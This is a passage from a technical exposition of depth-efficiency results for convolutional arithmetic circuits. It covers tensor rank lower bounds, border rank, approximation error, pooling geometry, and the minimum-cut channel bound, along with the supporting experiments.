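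The sum in step 2 is essential because multiplying vectors alone always gives a matrix of rank 1, however many vectors there are. The circuit first has to raise the rank above 1 by adding different products, and later multiplications can then increase it further.

For N = 8, there are four pairs of patches, and the same weights give each pair the matrix I. The second pooling combines the pairs into two groups of four patches, each with the tensor I ⊗ I. The third convolution passes channel 1 on unchanged, and the third pooling multiplies the two groups to give I ⊗ I ⊗ I ⊗ I. The function is now (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄)(1 + x₅x₆)(1 + x₇x₈). The tensor's matricization is the 16×16 identity, which has rank 16, so the shallow circuit needs 16 channels.

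Each further layer doubles the number of inputs and squares the rank:

| Inputs N | Hidden layers in the deep circuit | Weights in the deep circuit | Channels the shallow circuit needs | Weights in the shallow circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 26 | 4 | 36 |
| 8 | 3 | 58 | 16 | 272 |
| 16 | 4 | 122 | 256 | 8,448 |
| 32 | 5 | 250 | 65,536 | 4,259,840 |

The shallow circuit needs only ten more weights than the deep one at four inputs, but about 17,000 times as many at 32 inputs.

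The construction extends to any r and M. If r is at most M, the first convolution uses the vectors e₁, …, e_r. Each pair of patches then has an M×M matrix with r ones on its diagonal, which has rank r. If r is larger than M, the first convolution uses e₁, …, e_M and its remaining channels are 0, which gives rank M. Multiplying the N/2 pairs together gives rank min(r, M)^(N/2).

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that nearly every deep circuit has at least this rank. Let r₀ be the number of channels in the first hidden layer of the deep circuit. For all settings of its weights except a set of measure zero, the coefficient tensor has CP rank at least

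min(r₀, M)^(N/2).

The number of hidden channels a shallow circuit needs equals the CP rank, so the circuit needs at least min(r₀, M)^(N/2) channels to compute the same function.

For N = 16 and M = r₀ = 10, the bound is 10^8 channels. A shallow circuit of this size has N·M·Z + Z weights, or about 1.6 × 10^10, while the deep circuit has 3,010 weights if every hidden layer has 10 channels. The matrices for pairs of patches have rank 10, and the rank squares each time the group size doubles, reaching 100 for groups of four, 10^4 for groups of eight, and 10^8 for the full matrix. The full matrix has 10^8 rows and 10^8 columns, so its rank cannot be higher.

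A shallow circuit with 16 billion weights would be wasteful but possible to build. But for a 32×32 image with one patch per pixel, N is 1,024, and with M = r = 10 the lower bound for the shallow circuit is 10^512 channels, while the deep circuit has 204,610 weights.

The theorem also holds if the deep circuit shares its weights across locations, as an ordinary convolutional network does. The explicit weights above are already shared, because every location uses the same vectors e₁, e₂, … and every pair uses the same sum. With sharing, the deep circuit for N = 16 and M = r = 10 has only 410 different weights, 100 for each of the four convolutions and 10 for the output. The shallow circuit still needs at least 10^8 channels, even if it uses separate weights at each location.

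The bound does not depend on the number of channels in the later layers. Suppose the first hidden layer has 10 channels and every later layer has one. For N = 16, the deep circuit without sharing then has 1,687 weights, and the bound is still 10^8. The circuit's function is a product of eight factors, each depending on two neighbouring patches. Adding channels to the later layers lets the circuit compute more functions, but the theorem gives no higher bound for those functions.

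### Where the argument can fail

The explicit weights use only one channel after the second convolution, so each later tensor is a single tensor product and the Kronecker identity gives its rank exactly. With general weights, the later convolutions and the output sum several channels. The Kronecker identity then gives the rank of each term but not the rank of the sum, because high-rank matrices can cancel when added.

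In the simplest case, two channels have the same tensor and the output subtracts one from the other. Both terms may have rank 4, but the result is 0. Cancellation can also be partial. With N = 4, let channel 1 have the identity matrix I for both pairs of patches, and let channel 2 have the matrix D, with 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The function of channel 1 is (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) and that of channel 2 is (1 − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃x₄). Both I ⊙ I and D ⊙ D have rank 4. With output weights w₁ and w₂, the matrix [A] is diagonal, with the entries

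w₁ + w₂, w₁ − w₂, w₁ − w₂, w₁ + w₂.

For w₁ = ½ and w₂ = −½, two of these entries are 0, and the rank falls to 2. The function is then x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which a shallow circuit can compute with two channels. Depth does not reduce the number of channels in this case, although the terms weighted by w₁ and w₂ would each need four channels alone.

The Kronecker identity alone therefore proves the bound only for chosen weights. This shows that some function separates the two circuits, but not that nearly all the deep circuit's functions do. In this example, the rank is 4 unless w₁ = w₂ or w₁ = −w₂. These exceptions form two lines, which have zero area in the plane of possible weights. Cohen and colleagues use two lemmas about sets of measure zero to show that the weights causing cancellation in the whole circuit also form such a set.

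### Common mistakes

The proof depends on a cut that separates the two patches of each pair. If we instead assign the first half of the modes to the rows and the second half to the columns, the rank is at most r, whatever the weights. This is because the last pooling multiplies a tensor of the first half of the patches by a tensor of the second half. Under this cut, each product becomes a column times a row, which has rank 1, and the output adds r such products. For N = 16 and r = 10, the lower bound on the number of channels in the shallow circuit would then be at most 10, instead of 10^8. This weak bound does not mean that a small shallow circuit exists. Other cuts give ranks between these extremes.

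It is also tempting to leave out the matrices and multiply CP ranks directly. The CP rank of a tensor product is at most the product of the CP ranks, since we can multiply out the two sums, but it can be smaller. Christandl, Jensen and Zuiddam (2017), in *Tensor rank is not multiplicative under the tensor product*, give an example based on the 2×2×2 tensor

W = e₂ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₁ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₁ + e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₂.

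W has CP rank 3, so we might expect W ⊗ W to have CP rank 9. But adding a positive multiple of T = e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂ to W lowers its CP rank to 2. For instance, with a = e₁ + e₂ and b = e₁ − e₂,

W + T = ½(a ⊗ a ⊗ a − b ⊗ b ⊗ b).

Christandl and colleagues then write

W ⊗ W = (W + T) ⊗ (W + T) − (W + ½T) ⊗ T − T ⊗ (W + ½T).

The first term on the right needs at most 2 × 2 = 4 products of vectors, and each of the others needs at most 2, so the CP rank of W ⊗ W is at most 8.

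The gap widens when we multiply more copies, as a deep circuit does. Christandl and colleagues show that the tensor product of n copies of W has CP rank at most (2n + 1)·2^n. For n = 10 this is 21,504, whereas multiplying CP ranks would give 3^10 = 59,049. Matricization avoids the error of multiplying CP ranks. If we use one mode of W for the rows and two for the columns, the matrix has rank 2. Taking one mode from each of the ten copies for the rows gives a matrix of rank 2^10 = 1,024, which is a valid lower bound on the CP rank.

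The shortcut also fails if we replace CP rank with border rank. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest R such that tensors of CP rank at most R come arbitrarily close to it. For example, W has border rank 2. *Border rank is not multiplicative under the tensor product* (2018) proves that border ranks do not always multiply either.

Matricization shows that the CP rank of a tensor product of two matrices, such as I ⊗ I in the deep circuit, is the product of their ranks. After the next pooling, the factors are tensors of order 4 or more, and we can no longer assume that their CP ranks multiply.

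Another mistake is to write the bound as r^(N/2) instead of min(r, M)^(N/2). The matrix for a pair of patches is M×M, so its rank cannot exceed M even if the first layer has many more channels. With N = 16, M = 10 and r = 100, the incorrect formula gives 10^16 channels, but a shallow circuit can produce any coefficient tensor of this size with M^(N−1) = 10^15. The correct bound is 10^8, the same as for r = 10, although raising r from 10 to 100 increases the number of weights in the deep circuit from 3,010 to 156,100. To get a higher bound for the same number of patches, the deep circuit needs more representation functions as well as more channels in its first hidden layer.

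## Extending the bound to almost all weights and to approximation

The explicit weights for the deep circuit give a matrix [A] of rank min(r₀, M)^(N/2), but with other weights the channels can cancel and lower the rank. To prove the theorem, we must show that the weights giving a lower rank form a set of measure zero. The proof uses k×k minors, which are the determinants of the submatrices formed by choosing k rows and k columns of a matrix. A matrix has rank at least k exactly when some k×k minor is nonzero.

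### From one weight setting to almost all

Every entry of the coefficient tensor is a sum of products of weights. For N = 4, each product contains one output weight, two weights from the second convolution and four from the first, so the entry is a polynomial of degree 7 in the weights. A minor is a sum of products of entries, so it is also a polynomial in the weights.

The determinant of [A] is a polynomial in the circuit's weights. With N = 4 and M = r = 2, it has degree 28 in 26 weights. The explicit weights make [A] the 4×4 identity matrix, whose determinant is 1, so the polynomial is not zero everywhere. It therefore vanishes only on a set of measure zero, and almost all settings of the 26 weights give rank 4. In the earlier cancellation example, where only the output weights w₁ and w₂ vary, the determinant is (w₁ + w₂)²(w₁ − w₂)², which is zero only on the two lines already found.

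The zeros of a nonzero polynomial have measure zero, which we can prove by adding one variable at a time. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. We can write a nonzero polynomial in two variables, x and y, in powers of x with coefficients that are polynomials in y. At least one coefficient is not identically zero, and it vanishes for only finitely many values of y. For every other y, the polynomial has finitely many roots in x, so almost every horizontal line meets the zero set in finitely many points. The zero set therefore has no area by Fubini's theorem, which lets us find the area of a set by integrating the lengths of its slices. The same argument extends to any number of weights.

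The argument is the same for larger circuits. For N = 16 and M = r = 10, the matrix [A] has 10^8 rows, and its determinant is a polynomial of degree 3.1 billion in 3,010 weights. We don't have to write this polynomial out, because one weight setting where it is nonzero is enough to show that it is nonzero for almost all weights.

*Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* (2016) states that, for any cut, the rank of the matricization takes its largest possible value for almost all weights. There are finitely many cuts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. If we draw the weights from a continuous distribution, the rank is therefore maximal for every cut at once with probability 1. This does not establish whether training leads to such weights.

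### The layer-by-layer proof

Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem by working up through the layers, with one lemma for the first pooling and another for the later ones.

The first lemma concerns the matrices for pairs of patches. For patches 1 and 2, the second convolution gives P(γ) = Σ b(γ, α) · v(1, α) ⊗ v(2, α). Let X be the M×r₀ matrix with columns v(1, α), let Y be the matrix with columns v(2, α), and let D be the diagonal matrix with the weights b(γ, α) on its diagonal. Then

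P(γ) = X·D·Yᵀ.

The lemma is that this product has rank min(r₀, M) for almost all X, D and Y. Writing k for min(r₀, M), take the minor formed by the first k rows and columns. It is a polynomial in the weights, and it equals 1 when D is the identity and X and Y have ones on their main diagonals and zeros elsewhere. For M = r₀ = 2, we can write the determinant in full:

det P(γ) = det X · b(γ, 1) · b(γ, 2) · det Y.

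The rank is then below 2 only if the two weight vectors at one location are linearly dependent or one of the convolution weights is 0.

The second lemma deals with cancellation in later layers. Let y stand for all the weights in earlier layers, and let K₁(y), …, K_p(y) be matrices that depend continuously on y. Suppose that for almost all y, at least one of these matrices has rank k or more. Then for almost all combinations of y and new weights c₁, …, c_p, the sum c₁K₁(y) + … + c_pK_p(y) also has rank at least k. The proof has three steps:

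1. Fix a y for which one of the matrices, say K₁(y), has rank at least k, and choose a nonzero k×k minor of K₁(y).
2. The same minor of the weighted sum is a polynomial in c₁, …, c_p. It is nonzero at (1, 0, …, 0), so for this y only a set of measure zero of new weights gives a lower rank.
3. By Fubini's theorem, the volume of all bad combinations is the integral over y of the volume of the bad new weights. That volume is 0 for almost all y, so the integral is 0.

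For N = 16 and M = r = 10, the induction starts with eight pairs of patches with ten channels each. By the first lemma, all 80 matrices have rank 10 for almost all weights. The matrix for a group of four patches is a weighted sum of ten Kronecker products of pair matrices. Each product has rank 10 × 10 = 100 and does not depend on the weights of the sum, so by the second lemma the sum has rank at least 100 for almost all weights. Repeating this step twice gives the full matrix rank at least 10^8. The induction involves 80 + 40 + 20 + 1 = 141 matrices, each with its own exceptional set of weights. Each set has measure zero in the 3,010-dimensional space of weights, so their union does too.

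### Why weight sharing needs its own argument

The meaning of "almost all" depends on the space we measure in. With N = 16 and M = r = 10, the settings with shared weights form a 410-dimensional, measure-zero subset of the 3,010-dimensional space of unshared weights. The theorem for unshared weights would therefore hold even if every circuit with shared weights were an exception.

We have to repeat the argument in the 410-dimensional space. The minors are still polynomials in the shared weights, and the explicit weights are the same at every location, so they give us the one point we need where a minor is nonzero. The layer-by-layer proof changes only in the first lemma, where X and Y become the same matrix. For M = r₀ = 2, the determinant is then (det X)² · b(γ, 1) · b(γ, 2), which is still not identically zero.

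Statements about almost all tensors need the same caution. Cohen and Shashua note that almost all tensors of order N with M values per index have CP rank at least M^(N/2) when N is even. This bound need not hold for the tensors that a deep circuit of moderate size can produce, because they form a set of measure zero among all tensors.

### Limits of low-rank tensors

The theorem so far concerns exact computation, so a small shallow circuit might still approximate the deep circuit's function. Take the example of cancellation again, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.499. The function is

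0.001 + 0.999x₁x₂ + 0.999x₃x₄ + 0.001x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Its matrix has rank 4, but two channels can compute 0.999x₁x₂ + 0.999x₃x₄, which differs from it by at most 0.002 when all inputs are between −1 and 1.

A high CP rank does not even guarantee that the error has a positive minimum. An example is the earlier tensor W = e₂ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₁ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₁ + e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₂, which has CP rank 3. With the representation functions 1 and x, it is the coefficient tensor of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so a shallow circuit needs three channels to compute this sum exactly. However, two channels can compute

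n(1 + x₁/n)(1 + x₂/n)(1 + x₃/n) − n = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/n + x₁x₂x₃/n².

For n = 1,000 and inputs between −1 and 1, the error is about 0.003 at most, and we can make it as small as we like by increasing n. W is therefore a limit of tensors of CP rank 2, so its border rank is 2. With N factors instead of three, the same formula approximates x₁ + … + x_N with two channels for any N.

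We can check that W does not itself have CP rank 2 by splitting it into two matrices by the value of its first index. Index 1 gives S₁ with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and index 2 gives S₂ with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). For any number t, the determinant of S₂ − tS₁ is −t². If W were a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a′ ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′, this determinant would be a constant times (a₂ − ta₁)(a₂′ − ta₁′). This can equal −t² for every t only if a₂ and a₂′ are both 0, but then S₂ would be the zero matrix, which it is not.

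The name border rank comes from research on matrix multiplication, as *Tensor decompositions and algorithms, with applications to tensor learning* (2021) notes. The first explicit example, from 1979, was a tensor of CP rank 6 that is a limit of tensors of CP rank 5. The gap can be much larger. In *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, de Silva and Lim construct, for any r ≥ 2s, tensors of CP rank r + s that are limits of tensors of CP rank at most r. For example, a tensor of CP rank 300 can be a limit of tensors of CP rank 200.

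These approximations require very large weights. With n = 1,000, the two-channel circuit subtracts one number near 1,000 from another to get a result between about −3 and 3. de Silva and Lim prove that if tensors of CP rank at most r converge to a tensor of higher CP rank, and we write each as a weighted sum of r products of unit vectors, then at least two of the coefficients are unbounded. A limit on the size of the weights would therefore prevent arbitrarily good approximation. But the theorem does not limit the weights, so a bound on CP rank alone is not enough to rule out such approximation.

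### Matrices of bounded rank form a closed set

If every matrix in a convergent sequence has rank at most Z, then so does the limit. All (Z + 1)×(Z + 1) minors of the matrices in the sequence are 0, and minors depend continuously on the entries, so the limit's minors of that size are also 0.

Shallow circuits with Z channels give matrices of rank at most Z, and so do limits of such circuits. If the deep circuit's matrix has rank above Z, it therefore lies at a positive distance from the set of all these matrices. Cohen and colleagues use this to extend their theorem to approximation. For almost all weights of the deep circuit, a shallow circuit with fewer than min(r₀, M)^(N/2) channels cannot approximate the deep circuit's function arbitrarily well.

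The rank of any matricization is thus a lower bound on border rank as well as on CP rank, so it cannot be used to prove a bound above the border rank. For example, every matricization of W has rank at most 2, so matricization rank cannot be used to show that computing x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exactly takes three channels.

### How large the error must be

A positive distance may still be tiny. To find its size, let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of [A]. Measure the squared distance between two matrices by adding up the squared differences of their entries. If S is any matrix of rank at most Z, then

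squared distance between [A] and S ≥ σ_(Z+1)² + σ_(Z+2)² + …

The proof uses the singular value decomposition to write [A] as a sum of matrices σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of the decomposition's two orthogonal matrices.

1. The columns of S span a space of dimension at most Z. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto this space. The part of [A] outside the space is [A] − Π[A], and S cannot reduce it. The squared distance is therefore at least the squared norm of [A] minus the squared norm of Π[A].
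2. The squared norm of [A] is the sum of all σᵢ². The squared norm of Π[A] is the sum of σᵢ² times the squared length of Πuᵢ.
3. Each of these squared lengths is at most 1, and together they add up to at most Z. The sum is therefore largest when the Z largest singular values get the factor 1 and the others get 0. This gives at most σ₁² + … + σ_Z², and subtracting it leaves the bound.

For matrices, keeping the Z largest terms of the decomposition achieves this minimum (the Eckart–Young theorem). A shallow circuit may do worse, because the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ need not be tensor products of vectors for single patches.

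The bound applies directly to the network's outputs if the patches are independent and the representation functions are orthonormal, meaning that the average of f(d, x)·f(e, x) over the inputs is 1 for d = e and 0 otherwise. For example, 1 and x are orthonormal if x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Under these conditions, the mean squared difference between two outputs is the squared distance between their coefficient tensors. If the functions are linearly independent but not orthonormal, we can replace them with orthonormal combinations. This leaves the ranks unchanged but changes the singular values, so we have to compute those after the replacement.

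### A function of high rank that is easy to approximate

Let ten pairs of inputs each have the matrix diag(1, 0.1), with 1 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The number of inputs is N = 20, and the function is

(1 + 0.1x₁x₂)(1 + 0.1x₃x₄) … (1 + 0.1x₁₉x₂₀).

A circuit with two hidden layers can compute this function by pooling first within each pair and then across all ten pairs. The matrix [A] is the Kronecker product of ten copies of diag(1, 0.1), so its rank is 2^10 = 1,024. A shallow circuit therefore needs 1,024 channels to compute the function exactly.

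The singular values are products of ten numbers, each either 1 or 0.1. One is 1, ten are 0.1, 45 are 0.01, and the rest are smaller. Their squares add up to 1.01^10, about 1.1046. The largest singular value accounts for 1/1.1046 = 90.5% of this sum, and the largest eleven account for 1.1/1.1046 = 99.6%. A shallow circuit achieves these figures because every term is a tensor product of vectors. With one channel it computes the constant 1, and with eleven it computes 1 + 0.1(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₁₉x₂₀).

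The table compares this function with (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) … (1 + x₁₉x₂₀), whose matrix is the identity. Both have rank 1,024.

| Channels in the shallow circuit | Share of squared norm, factors diag(1, 0.1) | Share of squared norm, identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 1.1% |
| 56 | 99.99% | 5.5% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

A network that cannot approximate a function arbitrarily well may therefore still approximate it well. The first function meets the theorem's condition, but eleven channels reproduce it with a root-mean-square error of 6.5% of its norm on random inputs of 1 and −1. *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* similarly notes that a high rank does not in general imply a large relative distance from functions that split into one factor for each side of the cut.

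Small errors accumulate as the number of inputs grows. With 1,024 inputs, forming 512 pairs that each have the matrix diag(1, 0.1), a shallow circuit needs about 120 billion channels to account for even half the squared norm. This is far fewer than the 2^512 channels that exact computation requires, but it makes approximation impractical too.

### What gives a strong approximation bound

A strong bound requires singular values that decay slowly. If at least K of them are s or larger, the squared error with Z channels is at least (K − Z)s². Bruna applies this bound to a large group of similar singular values to separate a deep network from general shallow ones. In the extreme case, the identity matrix, all singular values are equal. For a 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, a shallow circuit needs 922 channels to account for 90% of the squared norm.

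Even then, a large mean squared error can come from a few wrong outputs. On inputs of 1 and −1, the product (1 + x₁x₂) … (1 + x₁₉x₂₀) is 1,024 if the two inputs in every pair agree and 0 otherwise, so it equals 1,024 times EQUAL. Approximating it by the constant 0 gives a relative squared error of 100%, but the output is wrong on only 1 in 1,024 inputs. How much the error matters depends on the task.

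A strong bound also does not automatically hold for almost all weights. Low rank requires minors to be exactly zero, which almost never happens by chance, whereas small singular values only require an inequality, which can hold with positive probability. If we draw the weights w₁ and w₂ in the example independently from a standard normal distribution, two channels can compute the function exactly with probability 0, but they can approximate it to within 1% of its norm with probability about 1.3%. Singular values vary continuously with the weights, so weights close to those that produce the identity matrix also give a strong bound. The set of these weights has positive volume, but the argument with minors does not show that it makes up most of the space.

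## Choosing which inputs index rows and which index columns

So far, the odd-numbered inputs have indexed the matrix's rows and the even-numbered inputs its columns, because splitting the inputs into a first and second half instead would give the deep circuit a far lower rank. The best split depends on the order in which a network combines its inputs.

### Separation rank

The rank on a cut has a meaning that does not mention matrices. Divide the inputs into two groups, I and J. The separation rank of a function h across this cut is the smallest R for which

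h = g₁(inputs in I) · g₁′(inputs in J) + … + g_R(inputs in I) · g_R′(inputs in J).

The functions g and g′ can be as complicated as we like, as long as each depends on only one group of inputs. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp introduced the idea in 2002 for numerical work with functions of many variables.

The function (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) has separation rank 1 if I contains inputs 1 and 2, because it is already a product of the required form. If I contains inputs 1 and 3 instead, we have to multiply out:

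1·1 + x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ + x₁x₃·x₂x₄.

This sum has four terms, the fewest possible. The numbers 1 and 4 are also the ranks of the two matricizations of the function's coefficient tensor, I ⊗ I.

*Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* proves that the two quantities always agree for a convolutional arithmetic circuit with linearly independent representation functions. The argument has two directions:

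1. Suppose the coefficient matrix has rank R. We can then write it as a sum of R terms, each a column times a row. The column gives one coefficient to every product of representation functions of the inputs in I, so it defines a function g of those inputs. The row defines a function g′ of the inputs in J in the same way. Thus h is a sum of R products g·g′.
2. Suppose h is a sum of R products g·g′. Evaluate h on a grid of templates for which the matrix F is invertible. Each product contributes a column of values of g times a row of values of g′, so the grid matrix has rank at most R. Because F is invertible, the coefficient matrix has the same rank.

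(The published proof of step 2 uses no templates. It projects each g and g′ onto the space spanned by products of representation functions and shows that the leftover parts cancel.)

The equality between separation rank and matrix rank can fail if the representation functions are linearly dependent. For example, if both functions are f(x) = x, the 2×2 identity matrix gives x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ = 2x₁x₂, which has separation rank 1 although the matrix has rank 2.

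### Distance from a product

If the separation rank is 1, the inputs in J can only rescale h as a function of the inputs in I. When h is a probability density, the two groups are then statistically independent. If the separation rank is higher, h cannot be written as a single product of a function of the inputs in I and a function of the inputs in J. The literature usually describes this as modelling correlation between the two groups.

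We can also measure how far h is from the nearest product. For orthonormal representation functions, keeping only the largest singular value σ₁ of the coefficient matrix gives that product, so the distance as a fraction of the norm of h is

D = √(1 − σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)).

A function with separation rank R has only R nonzero singular values, so σ₁² is at least 1/R of the sum of their squares, and the distance D is at most √(1 − 1/R), or about 0.71 for R = 2. A high separation rank does not guarantee a large distance. The earlier product of ten factors, (1 + 0.1x₁x₂) … (1 + 0.1x₁₉x₂₀), has D = 0.31 on the odd–even cut, and replacing each 0.1 with 1 raises D to 0.9995 without changing the rank.

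The explicit weights for the deep circuit make all nonzero singular values equal, which gives the largest D possible for that rank. The pooling-geometry paper leaves open how D behaves for other weights.

### Two cuts of a network with eight inputs

Let the deep circuit have eight inputs, pool neighbours as before, and have r₀, r₁ and r₂ channels in its three hidden layers.

On the odd–even cut, the explicit weights give each of the four pairs a matrix of rank min(r₀, M). The later poolings multiply these ranks, so the whole matrix has rank min(r₀, M)⁴. For M = r₀ = 10, the rank is 10,000, which is full rank.

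When inputs 1–4 index the rows and inputs 5–8 index the columns, each channel of the last hidden layer contributes a column vector times a row vector, so the matrix has rank at most r₂. These column vectors are all weighted sums of the same r₁ vectors, which the second pooling produces, so the rank is also at most r₁. Widening the last hidden layer alone may therefore not increase the rank.

### The pooling-geometry theorem

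*Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry* turns this comparison into a theorem about every cut. Its network pools four locations at a time, as image networks with 2×2 windows do. Let S be the number of first-layer windows that the cut splits, meaning that they have inputs on both sides. The largest rank the network can reach is then at least

min(r₀, M)^S.

The proof uses explicit weights like those above. With these weights, each split window multiplies the rank by min(r₀, M), and each unsplit window leaves it unchanged. Since the largest rank occurs for almost all weights, the lower bound holds for almost all weights.

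The theorem also gives an upper bound, which we compute one group at a time from the smallest groups to the whole input. A single patch gets the value 1. A group made by pooling four smaller groups gets the smaller of two numbers:

- M^m, where m is the number of the group's patches on the side of the cut that has fewer of them
- the number of channels in the layer that performs the pooling, times the product of the four smaller groups' values

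A group that lies entirely on one side has m = 0 and therefore the value 1. This keeps the bound small when the cut follows the boundaries of large groups. For N = 16, M = 10 and 10 channels in both hidden layers, the bounds are:

| Patches that index the rows | Windows split | Rank at least | Rank at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, …, 15 | 4 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9 to 12 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
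| 1 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

On an image with square 2×2 windows, the odd–even cut is a checkerboard, which splits every window. The cut between patches 1 to N/2 and the remaining patches separates the top half of the image from the bottom half and splits no windows. For a 32×32 image with one patch per pixel and M = 2, the checkerboard cut gives a rank of at least 2^256 if the first hidden layer has two or more channels. The top–bottom cut gives a rank no greater than the number of channels in the last hidden layer.

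Choosing different windows can reverse this. If each window combines the matching positions in the four quadrants of the image, the top–bottom cut splits every window and has high rank, while the checkerboard cut has low rank. For a shallow circuit, the bound on rank is the same for every cut.

Cohen and Shashua suggest that this explains why square windows suit photographs, where nearby pixels are more correlated than distant ones. This is plausible, but the theorem is about functions, not correlations in the data. If neighbouring pixels were always equal, a classifier could ignore half of them and would need no interaction between pixels of the two checkerboard colours. Whether a task requires a high separation rank depends on both what the classifier has to compute and how the pixels vary together.

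### An experiment with two pooling orders

To test the idea, Cohen and Shashua trained networks on artificial 32×32 black-and-white images. Each image shows a distorted oval with missing pixels inside. There were two tasks, each with 20,000 training and 4,000 test images:

- **Closedness.** The network decides whether the shape has few or many gaps. The score behind the labels is the number of pixels in the shape divided by the number after a standard procedure has filled small gaps. This depends on neighbouring pixels.
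- **Symmetry.** The network decides whether the shape resembles its left–right mirror image. This depends on pixels that may be far apart.

For each score, the top 40% of images formed one class and the bottom 40% the other, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The deep circuit had one patch per pixel, two representation functions (the pixel's value and 1 minus that value) and five hidden layers of equal width, with between 8 and 128 channels. One version used square pooling windows, and the other used "mirror" pooling, which combined locations with their horizontal reflections. For the cut between the left and right halves of the image, the square version has a rank of at most 128 with 128 channels, while the lower bound on the mirror version's rank is 2^256.

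Square pooling did clearly better on closedness, and mirror pooling on symmetry. Cohen and Shashua show the deep networks' accuracies in graphs and give figures in the text for the shallow network. With 4,096 channels, the shallow network's best accuracy was about 62% on closedness and 77% on symmetry. The deep networks did better on both tasks, even with the less suitable pooling windows.

They then replaced the products with average or max pooling and added ReLU activations. The deep networks showed the same pattern. The shallow network reached about 58% and 55% accuracy with average pooling and did no better than guessing with max pooling.

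The arithmetic circuits had more trouble fitting the training images than with overfitting. This would happen if the wrong windows made the required function hard to express, but also if they only made it harder to find by training, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Both tasks were also designed to match one of the pooling schemes, so the results show that the effect exists but not how large it is on ordinary images.

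### The minimum-cut bound

Pooling windows determine which inputs meet early. The number of channels in each layer matters too, and Levine, Yakira and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement*, give a bound that takes all of them into account. They draw the deep circuit as a graph in which every edge has a size:

- An edge of size M leads from each input to the first convolution at its location.
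- An edge leads from each convolution to the pooling step above it. Its size is the number of channels in that layer.
- An edge of the same size leads from each pooling step to the next convolution.

We separate the row inputs from the column inputs by removing edges until no path connects the two groups. The matrix's rank is at most the product of the sizes of the removed edges, so the tightest upper bound comes from the set of edges with the smallest product.

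The bound follows from writing [A] as a product of two matrices. Combining everything on the row side of the removed edges gives a matrix X, with a row for each setting of the row inputs' indices and a column for each combination of channels on the removed edges. Combining everything on the other side gives a matrix Y, with a row for each combination of channels and a column for each setting of the column inputs' indices. Then [A] = X·Y, so the rank of [A] is at most the number of columns of X, which is the product of the sizes of the removed edges.

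For eight inputs and the odd–even cut, we have to separate the members of all four pairs. Separating each pair requires cutting one edge, of size M or r₀, so the bound is min(r₀, M)⁴. For the cut into halves, it is enough to cut one edge of size r₂ or r₁, two edges of size r₀, or four of size M, so the bound is min(r₂, r₁, r₀², M⁴).

Levine and colleagues' general formula for the odd–even cut raises r₀ to the power N/4, an exponent that applies to windows of four. The windows here have size two, so there are N/2 pairs to separate and the exponent is N/2.

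The table also includes a cut between these extremes, where inputs 1, 2, 5 and 6 index the rows. The bound for this cut is min(r₁, r₀, M²)². M is 10 in all four networks.

| Channels r₀, r₁, r₂ | Odd–even | Alternate pairs | Halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100, 10, 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100, 100, 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10, 100, 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

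Almost all weights reach these values. Levine and colleagues prove a matching lower bound whenever M and all the channel numbers are powers of the same integer. For other numbers, we can get a lower bound by rounding each one down to a power of some integer p, computing the smallest product again, and choosing the p that makes it largest. For example, when M = 4 and the channel numbers are 4, 12 and 6, the upper bound for the cut into halves is 6, and p = 2 or p = 4 gives a lower bound of 4. In simulations by Levine and colleagues, the rank seldom fell below the upper bound, and then only slightly.

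The bound also covers the shallow circuit if we count removed edges that meet at the same pooling step as one edge, because they all carry the same channel. The shallow circuit has a single pooling step, so its rank is at most Z on any cut.

### How many channels each layer needs

Designers of convolutional networks had few firm principles for choosing the number of channels. According to Cohen and colleagues, most kept it equal across layers or increased it with depth to avoid bottlenecks. Levine and colleagues' bound suggests matching it to the distance over which inputs have to interact. If blocks of ξ neighbouring inputs alternate between indexing rows and indexing columns, the smallest product involves only M and the channel counts of layers 0 to log₂ ξ, rounded up. Interactions between neighbours therefore depend on the early layers, while interactions between distant parts also need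 wide later layers.

To test this, Levine and colleagues placed handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset at random positions on black 64×64 images. They shrank the digits to 8×8 pixels for the local task and enlarged them to 32×32 for the global task. The networks had a 3×3 convolution followed by six hidden layers with ReLU activations and 2×2 max pooling. The "wide-base" network had 4r, 4r, 2r, 2r, r and r channels in these layers, and the "wide-tip" network had the same numbers in reverse. Both had 31r² + 50r weights.

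The experiment used 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The wide-base network did better on the small digits and the wide-tip network did better on the large ones, though the gap narrowed as r grew. Even with equal numbers of weights, the wide-base network does more arithmetic, because early layers apply their weights at many more locations. This could help explain its better performance on small digits, but not its worse performance on large ones. The networks used ReLU and max pooling, which the theorem does not cover, so the result supports the rule of thumb but does not test the bound.

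### The same quantity in quantum physics

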